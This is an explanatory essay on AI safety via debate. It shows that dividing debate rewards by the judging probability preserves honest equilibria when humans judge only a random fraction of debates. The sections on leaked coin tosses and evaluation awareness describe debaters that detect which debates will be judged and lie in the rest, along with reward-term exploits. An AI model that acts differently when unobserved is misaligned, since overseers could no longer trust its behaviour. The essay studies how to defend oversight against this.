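# Preserving debater incentives when only a random fraction of debates is judged by humans

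## Why might humans judge only some of the debates?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check by themselves. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method to address a limit of ordinary human feedback, in which people rate what an AI system produces and the system learns to earn high ratings. Raters can easily tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but they may overlook a subtle flaw in a long proof or a large piece of software, and training then rewards the flaw. In a debate, the opposing AI system has an incentive to find the flaw because pointing it out can help it win.

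### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner scores +1 and the loser −1.

The debaters' scores always add up to zero, so one can gain only if the other loses. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, people can use a debater's opening answer without running the debate.

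Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches, the flights or the February weather, because each debater picks the point that most damages the other's case. A short debate therefore follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the judge has to settle only the point at the end of that path.

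In a mathematical version of this, a simple algorithm with a polynomial time limit replaces the human judge, and both debaters play perfectly. Debate can then decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it runs. If the same kind of algorithm instead checks a single system's answers, it reaches only NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to get anywhere near PSPACE.

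One proposal is to train debaters by self-play, in which one model learns by arguing both sides, as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Each side only has to beat the current version of the other, so the task gets harder as the debaters get better.

### Why honest argument might win

The whole scheme rests on one claim from Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." To see what would follow from it, suppose that a debater facing a particular opponent wins 70% of judged debates by arguing honestly and 40% by arguing dishonestly. Arguing honestly means making true and relevant claims and exposing the opponent's false ones.

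The expected value of a reward is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Honest argument has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and dishonest argument has one of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. Rewards in single debates vary around these averages. Their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.84 for honest argument and 0.96 for dishonest argument. A policy gradient method trains a model by sampling its outputs and making each one more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward is negative. Over enough debates, this should shift the debater towards honesty.

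But the opponent is learning too, so we need to look at the equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, a liar facing a capable opponent can do better by switching to the truth, so a pair that includes a liar is not an equilibrium. Two honest debaters have no such reason to switch. Irving and colleagues therefore hope that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

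Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hope. Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits and a program as the judge. Shown six random pixels of an image, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game. A search procedure chose the moves, with no trained debaters, human judge or language, so the result supports the claim only loosely. Irving and colleagues also describe how training could go wrong even if the claim is true. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

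The obfuscated arguments problem is a more serious threat to the claim. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent knows there is an error but cannot find it, which makes the lie harder to refute than to tell. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a remedy for arguments whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probability of individual subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of arguments with a protocol under which, given enough repetitions, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. This is more than an equilibrium requires. The advantage of honesty has therefore been proved for certain idealised debates, but it remains an assumption for debates in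 ordinary language before human judges, and the rest of the argument about human time relies on that assumption.

### What a verdict costs

Irving and colleagues acknowledged, under the heading "Human time is expensive", that there may not be enough of it to judge every debate. As a hypothetical but plausible example, if a training run had 100,000 debates and a careful verdict took fifteen minutes, judging them all would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of one person's working time. Long tasks take even more time to judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and they consider fast human judgments of such attempts hopelessly impractical.

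The total human time spent judging is the number of debates humans judge multiplied by the time each one takes. Reducing either number lowers the total, but theorists have so far worked mostly on the time per debate.

### Fewer human judgments within each debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers tasks made up of a long series of steps, some of which require human judgment. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one of the instructions is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. A human who checked everything would have to make a judgment at every step that requires one. In the simplest version of the protocol, one debater writes out all the steps, the other names a step as mistaken, and the human checks only that step.

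The number of human judgments in such a debate is provably constant, so it does not grow with the length T of the task. The honest debater does work that grows only slightly faster than T, and wins even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. If human answers vary from person to person or day to day, the number of judgments rises to the order of K², where K measures how much small shifts in the probabilities of individual human answers can shift the probability of the final outcome. In the caffeine example, a debater might state a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a given study flawed. If the opponent objects, a group of raters judges the study, and the debater wins if the fraction who find it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

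A constant number of human judgments can still be large. With the constants given in the protocol for varying human answers, an objection to a single step requires roughly 20 million samples of human judgment even when K = 1. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a machine-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. A practical version could probably manage with far fewer samples, but the theorem only describes how the number of samples grows, not how many would be needed in practice.

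This approach depends mainly on two assumptions. First, the debaters must accurately predict how a human would answer any question that comes up, because they consult these predictions while they argue and only the judge's questions go to real people. Second, the debater who defends an answer must write out an argument that a sufficiently patient human could check in full. For a programmer, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call a significant sacrifice. According to Li and colleagues, if an argument splits into q subclaims at each of d levels, doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment, but the debaters' computing time is on the order of q<sup>d</sup>, which is infeasible in most cases.

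Their own protocol avoids writing everything out, but the debate has to be repeated. Suppose Alice rests a claim on a majority of the published papers in a field and says that two thirds of them support it. If the claim is false, she must have mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks a random paper from those she counts as support, the chance that it is mislabelled is at least 1 in 4. With d levels of such claims, each run of the debate ends in one human judgment and catches the lie with a probability of at least 1 in 4<sup>d</sup>. Catching it nearly every time takes on the order of 4<sup>d</sup> runs, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. When each claim rests on dozens of papers, this requires more than one human judgment but far fewer than a search of the full tree.

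In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use a finer unit, the number of bits the judge must read from the question and the debate. In their main construction, one debater again writes out the whole computation. Alice gives the output of every gate in a logical circuit that computes the answer, and Bob names one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits for a circuit of s gates, and three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. From this they show that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. No protocol can do much better, since the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

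For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20 queries. This is the base-2 logarithm of a million, and it is a lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate, and a circuit of a trillion gates would raise it to about 43, which is still very few. However, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who behaves like a fixed, known function. The paper lists the cases of limited debaters and of a judge who must consult human values as open problems. Each query also reads only one bit of a transcript, which is much less than forming a considered opinion about whether a study is sound.

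Even if all of this carried over to real debates, every contested debate would still need some human attention. At one minute each, 100,000 such debates would take almost 1,700 hours.

### Fewer debates judged

The total judging time also depends on how many debates humans judge. Suppose the budget is 500 hours and each debate takes fifteen minutes to judge, which allows 2,000 verdicts. The simplest response is to run 2,000 debates and judge them all. The debaters then face exactly the rewards of full judging, but they get a fiftieth of the practice.

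Irving and colleagues suggested instead training a model to predict the human verdict, which could then score every debate cheaply. People would judge some debates, and the model would learn from their verdicts and judge most of the rest. They argued that because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, the judge can be weaker than the debaters and need less training data. They also argued that developers can measure its accuracy by showing the same debates to the model and to a human. Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and expect language models to supply the training reward, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The drawback is that debaters are then rewarded according to a model's verdicts, and they may learn to exploit its mistakes.

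The remaining option is to choose debates at random. Once a debate is over, it goes to a human judge with probability p, the judging probability. If a human judges it, the debater's reward is the verdict divided by p, and otherwise the reward is zero. With p = 0.02, humans judge about 2,000 of the 100,000 debates, which fits the same budget of 500 hours. A judged win earns +50 and a judged loss earns −50.

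Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, describes a related use of chance in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a page on Arbital. An autonomous system consults a human about each decision with a very small probability, say 0.001%, and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. One person could oversee a great many machines this way and spend hours on each case. But the scheme depends on a good predictor of human judgment, as a learned judge does. Scaled rewards need no predictor, because only real human verdicts enter training.

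Dividing the reward by p is meant to make up for the rarity of verdicts, since a reward fifty times larger offsets a one-in-fifty chance of receiving it. But on average, humans will never see forty-nine out of fifty of a debater's lies, and the debater's reward depends entirely on the few debates they judge. If honest argument was the best strategy when a human judged every debate, does it remain the best strategy when most debates go unjudged?

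## Why does dividing the reward by the judging probability keep honest argument optimal?

Honest argument stays optimal because a debater has to argue before anyone knows whether a human will judge the debate. An unjudged debate gives zero reward however the debater argued, whereas people who evade tax and escape an audit keep the money. Honest and dishonest argument therefore earn different rewards only in the debates that humans judge.

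### The proof

Let t be the full transcript of a debate: the question, both answers and every statement. Let r be the verdict a human would give on the first debater, +1 or −1. Judges can disagree about the same transcript, so let v(t) be the average verdict on it. Once the debate is over, a random number generator sets I to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and a human judges the debate if I is 1. The scaled reward is I·r/p. Let E[X | t] be the average of X over everything that can still vary once the transcript is complete. The expected value of the scaled reward then follows in four steps.

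1. Since p is a constant, E[I·r/p | t] = E[I·r | t]/p.
2. The coin is independent of the verdict, so the average of their product is the product of their averages: E[I·r | t] = p·v(t).
3. Dividing by p gives E[I·r/p | t] = v(t). Under full judging, the expected reward for the same transcript is also v(t).
4. Two strategies σ₁ and σ₂ produce each transcript with some probability P(t | σ₁, σ₂). The coin comes later and cannot change these probabilities. With or without sampling, the first debater's expected reward is therefore the sum of P(t | σ₁, σ₂)·v(t) over all transcripts.

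Dividing the reward by the judging probability gives every pair of strategies the same expected payoffs as under full judging. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent, so the best responses are the same too. In an equilibrium each strategy is a best response to the other, so the equilibria are also the same. If every equilibrium under full judging is honest, every equilibrium under sampling is honest.

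Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe debate as a zero-sum game in which each debater's utility lies between −1 and 1. Every equilibrium of such a game gives the first debater the same expected utility, called the value of the game. Dividing the reward by the judging probability leaves this value unchanged, although single rewards of ±50 lie far outside the original range. One of their central problems is to find the questions for which every optimal strategy gives only true answers. The optimal strategies are the same with and without sampling, so this set of questions is also the same. They also point out that the argument after both debaters have stated their answers is a zero-sum game with its own value. The four steps apply there too, so a debater has no reason to change its approach halfway through.

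It is simplest to use one coin for both debaters. Their rewards are then I·r/p and −I·r/p, which add up to zero in every debate. With separate coins I₁ and I₂, the sum is (I₁ − I₂)·r/p. This averages zero, so the expected rewards are still right, but at p = 0.02 only one debater would receive a reward in about 3.9% of debates. Separate coins also nearly double the judging time, because a human has to read the debate if either coin comes up 1. Irving and colleagues argued that carrying information over from earlier debates does not change optimal play because each debate is zero-sum, and a shared coin keeps each debate zero-sum.

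### The running example

With the earlier win rates of 70% for honest argument and 40% for dishonest argument, and p = 0.02, the chances of each reward are as follows.

| | Judged win (+50) | Judged loss (−50) | Unjudged (0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.98 | +0.4 |
| Dishonest argument | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.98 | −0.2 |

The expected reward per debate is 0.014 × 50 − 0.006 × 50 = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for honest argument and 0.008 × 50 − 0.012 × 50 = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for dishonest argument, the same averages that full judging gives. Over 100,000 debates, a debater that always argued honestly would have about 1,400 judged wins and 600 judged losses. Multiplying the difference of 800 by 50 gives an expected total reward of 40,000, the same as if humans judged every debate with a reward of ±1. The best strategy is therefore the same, although the individual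 rewards are much noisier, which affects how fast a debater learns.

### Scaling also preserves the judge's mistakes

The proof holds whether the average verdict v(t) is high because the debater was right or because it misled the judge. If the numbers in the example were reversed, so that dishonest argument won 70% of judged debates and honest argument won 40%, dishonest argument would receive an expected scaled reward of +0.4 and honest argument −0.2, exactly as if every debate were judged.

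*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw only helps if the judge recognises it as one, and tests whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One of its assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions that people judge. Dividing the reward by the judging probability only preserves the incentives debaters would have if humans judged every debate. It cannot make this assumption true, so the case for honesty has to come from the debate game and its judges.

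For the same reason, the result also covers versions of debate in which one side may lie. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's design, the second debater attacks the first debater's solution as hard as possible, whether or not it is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare this role to a defence attorney's, and they care only about the quality of the first debater's solution. If humans judged a random fraction of these debates, scaled rewards would preserve both debaters' incentives, including the second debater's incentive to attack correct work.

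### When the factor 1/p is unnecessary

If p is the same for every debate and the verdict is the only source of reward, the developer can leave out the division. A debater that receives the plain verdict on judged debates and zero on the rest has an expected reward of p·v(t) for each transcript, so every expected payoff is p times its value under full judging. In the running example, honest argument earns 0.008 on average and dishonest argument earns −0.004. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so every preference and equilibrium stays the same.

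Random judging therefore does most to keep honesty optimal in this simple case, and the factor 1/p only restores the reward's original scale. That scale matters for approximate results. Without the factor, the advantage of honesty shrinks from 0.6 to 0.012, so a dishonest debater within 0.02 of its best possible reward may look almost optimal, even though it would be 0.6 short under full judging. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on approximate equilibria, in which the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. Applying such a result to unscaled rewards requires multiplying the tolerance by p.

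There are three cases in which leaving out the factor can change the best strategy itself.

### Rewards that apply to every debate

Training may include an unsampled reward term, which applies whether or not a human judges the debate. Suppose developers penalize long arguments, and honest arguments are longer because they need more evidence. A dishonest debater then receives a smaller penalty in every debate, which amounts to a bonus of, say, 0.05.

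Without scaling, honest argument earns 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 and dishonest argument earns 0.02 × (−0.2) + 0.05 = 0.046, so dishonesty is the better strategy even though it would lose most judged debates. With scaling, honest argument earns 0.4 and dishonest argument earns −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, as they would under full judging. Any bonus above 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 favors dishonesty without scaling, but with scaling the bonus must exceed 0.6. Scaling would not correct for a bonus of 0.7, which would favor dishonesty even under full judging.

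The developer could get the same ranking by multiplying the length penalty by p, or by penalizing length only in judged debates. The ranking depends on the ratio between the verdict term and the other terms.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar trade-off using the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In its model, a solver answers questions and an auditor sometimes checks the answers. The solver's incentive to behave well is p<sub>audit</sub>(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>M</sub>) − Ω, where p<sub>audit</sub> is the chance of a check, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>M</sub> are the rewards after a check finds good or bad behaviour, and Ω is the gain from bad behaviour that the solver collects with or without a check. With a 2% chance of a check, rewards of +1 and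 −1 and a gain of 0.05, the incentive is 0.02 × 2 − 0.05 = −0.01, so the solver does better by behaving badly. Dividing both rewards by 0.02 raises the incentive to 2 − 0.05 = 1.95, the same as if the auditor checked every answer at the original rewards.

However, their auditor is also trained with rewards, so it checks less when it expects to find less. In the model's mixed equilibrium, where both sides randomise, the chance of a check is Ω/(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>M</sub>). If the gap between the solver's rewards becomes fifty times larger, the chance of a check becomes fifty times smaller, and the solver behaves no better than before. Agarwal and colleagues find that this equilibrium is not generally stable, so training need not settle there. The developer should still fix p in advance and let a random number generator choose which debates are judged, because a judge who could check less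 as the rewards grew would undo the effect of scaling.

Reward terms that apply to every debate, judged or not, also matter in practice. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) penalized its models on every output for drifting from the model they started from, a common way to stop training from distorting a language model. The penalty was 0.005 per nat, a unit for the difference between two probability distributions, and the paper compared models at up to 64 nats, where the penalty comes to 0.32. If a debater faced the same penalty and its reward were not divided by the judging probability, then at p = 0.02 it would gain at most 0.04 in expected reward by going from losing every debate to winning every debate. It would do better to stay close to its starting point, whatever the judges thought of its arguments.

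In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a rare, large penalty works as well as a frequent, small one. They trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters against a learned reward model and audited a random share p of its outputs with more accurate reward models. Unaudited outputs kept their ordinary reward, including any excess over the accurate models' reward, which the paper calls rent. Audited outputs received the accurate reward minus a fine F for each unit of rent above a tolerance. The expected fine p·F was always 1, and the settings included p = 0.02 with F = 50 and p = 0.2 with F = 5. Other language models then compared the trained model's answers with those of its starting point, and preferred the trained model 67.2% of the time after training with rare, large fines, 71.4% with frequent, small ones, and 66.6% without audits.

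This result counts only partly against scaled rewards, because the experiment equalized expected fines but not expected rewards. Each further unit of rent above the tolerance brought in 1 with probability 1 − p and added 1 to the expected fine, for an expected net loss of p. That loss was 0.02 with the rare audits and 0.2 with the frequent ones, so the incentive against rent was ten times weaker with the rare audits. Scaled verdicts avoid this problem because a debater keeps no verdict reward from an unjudged debate. But Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the variance of the rewards, and scaled verdicts share that weakness.

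### Questions with different judging probabilities

A developer may want humans to judge some kinds of question more often than others. Suppose a debate about medicine takes ten times as long to judge as one about arithmetic, so humans judge 1% of the medical debates and 10% of the arithmetic ones. Without scaling, an arithmetic debate then counts ten times as much toward the debater's average reward as a medical one.

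Leaving the reward unscaled would do no harm if the debater could choose a separate strategy for each question, because the same factor multiplies all its options on that question. But one neural network answers all the questions, and what it learns from one kind of debate can change how it argues in another. Suppose that explaining every step raises the expected verdict by 0.3 in medical debates and lowers it by 0.1 in arithmetic debates, where it uses up the word limit. If the two kinds are equally common and humans judge every debate, the habit raises the average reward by 0.1. If humans judge only 1% of medical debates and 10% of arithmetic debates, and the reward is not scaled, the habit changes the expected reward by 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 on medicine and 0.10 × (−0.1) = −0.01 on arithmetic, an average loss of 0.0035. Training would then discourage the habit even though it improves the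 verdict on average.

Dividing each verdict by the judging probability for its own question restores the gain of 0.1. Humans still judge few medical debates, but each medical verdict now counts for a hundred debates and each arithmetic verdict for ten.

### Judging probabilities that depend on the transcript

Another natural choice is to send humans the debates that look most suspicious or most closely fought. The judging probability then depends on what the debaters write, so they can influence it. Without scaling, the expected reward for a transcript is p(t)·v(t). A debater that expects to lose wants to avoid a human judge, because the zero reward for an unjudged debate is better than a loss. Its opponent expects to win and so wants a human judge. Each may therefore use its statements to attract or avoid attention instead of arguing about the question.

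Suppose a debater faces a hard question on which honest argument wins 45% of judged debates and dishonest argument wins 40%. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the average verdicts are −0.1 and −0.2, so honesty is the better choice. But suppose humans judge 10% of debates in which the debater argues honestly and openly, and only 1% of those in which it makes false claims in a bland, uncontroversial style. If the reward is not divided by these probabilities, honest argument receives an average reward of 0.10 × (−0.1) = −0.01 and dishonest argument 0.01 × (−0.2) = −0.002. The debater would then drift towards bland, dishonest argument because humans rarely judge it.

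Scaling the reward removes this advantage. When a human judges transcript t, the debater receives the verdict divided by p(t), the probability that t is judged. The expected reward is p(t)·v(t)/p(t) = v(t), which is −0.1 for honesty and −0.2 for dishonesty. A loss in the bland style is one tenth as likely to reach a human, but the penalty when it does is ten times as large, 100 instead of 10.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the same correction to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker grades the model's answers. The checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, so the method audits each accepted answer with a known probability, which may depend on the question and the answer. It weights each error found by one over that probability. This gives an unbiased estimate of how a small change to the model would change its rate of accepted errors. The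 estimate misses errors in accepted answers that have no chance of an audit, and it does not correct for systematic mistakes in the audits.

### Where the idea comes from

Survey statisticians also divide by the selection probability. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) presented a general technique for samples in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. Suppose a survey to estimate a region's total income includes each city household with probability 1 in 50 and each rural household with probability 1 in 10. Adding up the incomes in the sample would give rural households too much weight. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each income by that household's selection probability, so a city household counts for fifty households and a rural one for ten. *Unequal probability sampling*, a textbook chapter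 on the method, calls the factor 1/π the design weight, where π is the selection probability. It also defines a variable that is 1 for units in the sample and 0 for all others, which is equivalent to the coin I. If the households are debates and their incomes are verdicts, the estimated total is the sum of the scaled rewards.

A household usually can't change its chance of selection by changing how it earns its income. Debaters may be able to change theirs by how they argue, so work on decision markets offers a closer precedent. In these markets, experts predict what would happen under each of several actions, and a decision maker uses the predictions to choose one. Only the predictions about the chosen action can be checked.

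*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, uses the example of a manager who wants to hire one of two developers to illustrate the problem. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn a reward for correcting the prediction about A, but only if the manager hires A, and an honest report would leave B ahead. So the expert has a reason to push B's figure below 70% by claiming that B is incompetent, and then collect the reward when the manager hires A.

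Their remedy is to choose the action at random, giving each one a positive probability d, and to divide the score for the chosen action by its d. The expert receives the score divided by d with probability d, so d cancels out. The expert's expected total is then the sum of the expected scores for every action, as if the manager could try them all. The expert therefore gains nothing on average by manipulating the choice, and honest prediction is the best strategy. Similarly, when a debater's style affects its chance of being judged, dividing its reward by that chance removes the incentive to manipulate it. Chen and Kash had earlier studied the problem for a single expert in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*.

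Chen and colleagues also prove that every action needs a positive probability. If two experts disagree only about an action that the manager will never choose, any given report earns both of them the same expected score, because nobody will check the part they disagree on. So no scoring rule can make each expert strictly prefer to report their own belief. The probabilities can be small, but the manager's worst-case loss grows without limit as any of them approaches zero.

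Nobody seems to have published the 1/p rule for debate, and Irving and colleagues do not mention it. The proof above is a new application of the older results, which is untested in the debate literature.

### The conditions

The rule depends on four conditions.

- The developer must know the judging probability of each debate. If humans actually judge 1% of debates and the developer divides by 0.02, all the expected verdict rewards are half what they should be. This can upset their balance with a length penalty, but it does not change how they rank against each other. Errors that vary with the transcript are worse. For example, judges might give up on the debates they find most confusing. Those debates would then have a lower judging probability than the records show, and a losing debater would gain by being confusing.
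- The probability must be above zero for every transcript that the debaters could produce. If a rule sends humans only those debates that exceed some suspicion score, all the others have a probability of zero and no weight can make up for the missing verdicts. Any strategy that stays below the score earns zero from verdicts however bad its arguments are.
- The reward must enter the debater's objective linearly, so that only its average matters. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption when they take their experts to be risk-neutral. A debater that minds a 1.2% chance of losing 50 more than a 60% chance of losing 1 may choose differently under scaled rewards.
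- The coin must be independent of everything the debaters know while they argue. The judging probability may depend on the transcript, but once the transcript is complete, the result of the toss must be pure chance. If a debater could predict it, even imperfectly, it could argue honestly in the debates that humans were likely to judge and lie in the rest.

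## What if debaters can tell which debates will be judged?

A debater can treat some debates differently from others if it has any clue about which ones will be judged. For example, judges may work only on weekdays while each question comes with a date, or they may rarely judge questions about chemistry. This worry is realistic because, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers have found open-weight and proprietary models that detect signs of an evaluation, and such models may behave differently when they detect them.

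### How a clue changes the stakes

Let s be whatever the debater can observe that bears on the coin, and let p<sub>s</sub> be the true chance that humans judge a debate with that clue. The developer doesn't know about the clue and still divides every verdict by p. Given the clue and the transcript, the expected scaled reward is

E[I·r/p | t, s] = p<sub>s</sub>·v(t)/p = (p<sub>s</sub>/p)·v(t).

The clue therefore multiplies the debater's expected gain or loss from the verdict by p<sub>s</sub>/p. This ratio averages 1 over all debates, so the stakes rise in some debates by as much as they fall in others.

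As long as p<sub>s</sub> is above zero, the ratio is positive and the debater's options keep the same order. Honest argument still earns more than dishonest argument, but by a smaller margin. If p<sub>s</sub> is zero, the verdict gives the debater no reason to prefer either. An unsampled reward term, such as a length penalty, can reverse the order because it keeps its full size however small p<sub>s</sub> is. This all assumes that the debater can read the clue but can't change it. A debater that can change it may do so to lower the stakes of a debate it is losing.

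Suppose the debater can tell two halves of the debates apart, and humans judge 3.9% of one half and 0.1% of the other. The average is 2%, as planned, so the developer multiplies every verdict by 50. Dishonest arguments are shorter, which earns them a bonus of 0.05 in every debate. With the win rates from the running example, the expected rewards are as follows.

| | Stakes multiplied by | Honest argument | Dishonest argument, with bonus |
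|---|---|---|---|
| Half judged at 3.9%, weight 50 | 1.95 | +0.78 | −0.34 |
| Half judged at 0.1%, weight 50 | 0.05 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Either half, weighted by its true rate | 1 | +0.40 | −0.15 |

In the rarely judged half, the advantage of honesty before the bonus shrinks from 0.6 to 0.03, so a bonus of 0.05 outweighs it. The debater then does best by arguing dishonestly in that half and honestly in the other. The developer may not notice, because out of 100,000 debates, humans would judge about 1,950 from the often judged half and 50 from the rarely judged half. The debater would be honest in 97.5% of the debates humans read, despite lying in half of all debates.

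Dividing each verdict by the true judging rate for its half fixes this. A verdict then counts for about 26 debates in the first half and 1,000 in the second, and honesty regains its full advantage in both. The rare verdicts in the second half become very noisy, so judging both halves at 2% would usually be better if the developer can arrange it.

Either repair requires the developer to find the clue. The developer could look for it by breaking down the records of which debates humans judged by topic, length and time of day. The difference between the two halves would be obvious, since the developer would expect about 1,000 verdicts from each. Small groups are harder to check. At a true rate of 2%, a group of 100 debates has a 13% chance of receiving no verdicts, so a lack of verdicts in a group that size is weak evidence that humans never judge such debates.

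If a debater could predict the coin perfectly, no choice of weights would fix its incentives. Its p<sub>s</sub> would be 1 in 2% of debates and 0 in the other 98%, and in that 98% even a tiny bonus for dishonesty would be enough to make it argue dishonestly.

### When to toss the coin

If the developer tosses the coin only after both debaters have finished, there is no result to leak while they argue. Tossing it before the debate and hiding the result would in theory give the same expected rewards, because the proof needs independence and doesn't depend on the order of events. In practice, the result can leak. The software might send debates with a human judge to a different queue, add a line to the prompt or allow a longer transcript. A human judge who asked questions during the debate would reveal the result immediately.

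A late draw can still be predictable. If the developer judges every fiftieth debate, a debater that knew its place in the sequence would know whether its debate would be judged. Debaters could also predict a draw made with a random number generator if they could discover its starting value.

A quota can also reveal that some debates won't be judged. A developer might have judges decide exactly one of every fifty debates to keep their workload steady. If the selected debate comes early in the block and later debaters can find out, they know that nobody will judge them. The developer can avoid this by drawing the debate only after all fifty are over. Each debate still has a 1/50 chance of being judged. The draws within a block are no longer independent, but the proof still holds because it applies to one debate at a time.

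Only the result of the current draw has to be secret. The debaters may know that p is 2%, and training will reveal to them which past debates humans judged. Knowing this does no harm if past draws carry no information about future ones.

### Evidence from inspections

Economists have studied predictable checks on people and firms for decades, and the results fit the p<sub>s</sub>/p rule fairly well. The clearest real case of a known zero probability of being checked is air monitoring in the United States. Many sites measure particulate pollution only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that particulate pollution near these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit,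 and it was almost zero after a spell of clean air. Sites that measured every day showed no gap. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were involved.

Zou's average effect of 1.6% is small, but a county can't switch its factories and traffic on and off at will. A language model might easily change its style of argument from one debate to the next, so the size of Zou's effect is a poor guide to what would happen in debate. The pattern is more informative, because the gaming appeared mostly where a bad measurement would have had serious consequences.

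Advance notice can also weaken compliance between checks. In May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by prearranged video call, while most other food businesses still had surprise visits. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, Makofske (2024) looked at five violations that either kind of inspection would catch, because they involve a thermometer or a chemical test strip. The video calls found 53% fewer of them, and this decrease disappeared entirely when surprise visits returned. Violations of all kinds fell by 39% during the video calls, though part of that decrease may reflect what a camera misses. The first surprise visits afterwards found 25% more violations than inspections had found before the video calls began. The kitchens seem to have tidied up before each call and let standards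 slip the rest of the time.

Unannounced inspections can also be predictable. State inspectors must visit American nursing homes at least every 15 months, and although they come without warning, 74% of visits fall 40 to 60 weeks after the last one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, estimated each home's effort from daily staffing records and measures of care, such as the use of antipsychotic drugs. The chance of an inspection stays low until about week 35 and then climbs quickly. Effort falls during the 20 weeks after an inspection, even though inspectors may return in that period to check on corrections. It stays low in the middle of the cycle and rises as the next inspection approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern.

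Gandhi and colleagues then simulated other timetables with the same number of inspections. They estimate that the present system saves 886 lives a year by inducing effort, and that it would save 10% more if the timing were unpredictable and 12.9% fewer if it were perfectly predictable. These figures come from a model, not a trial. Each further increase in the risk of inspection adds less effort, so a constant moderate risk produces more effort on average than a high risk concentrated in a few weeks. The same reasoning applies to the two halves in the earlier example. Raising the judging rate from 2% to 3.9% in one half gains nothing, because the debater was already honest there, while cutting it to 0.1% in the other half means the debater is no longer honest there.

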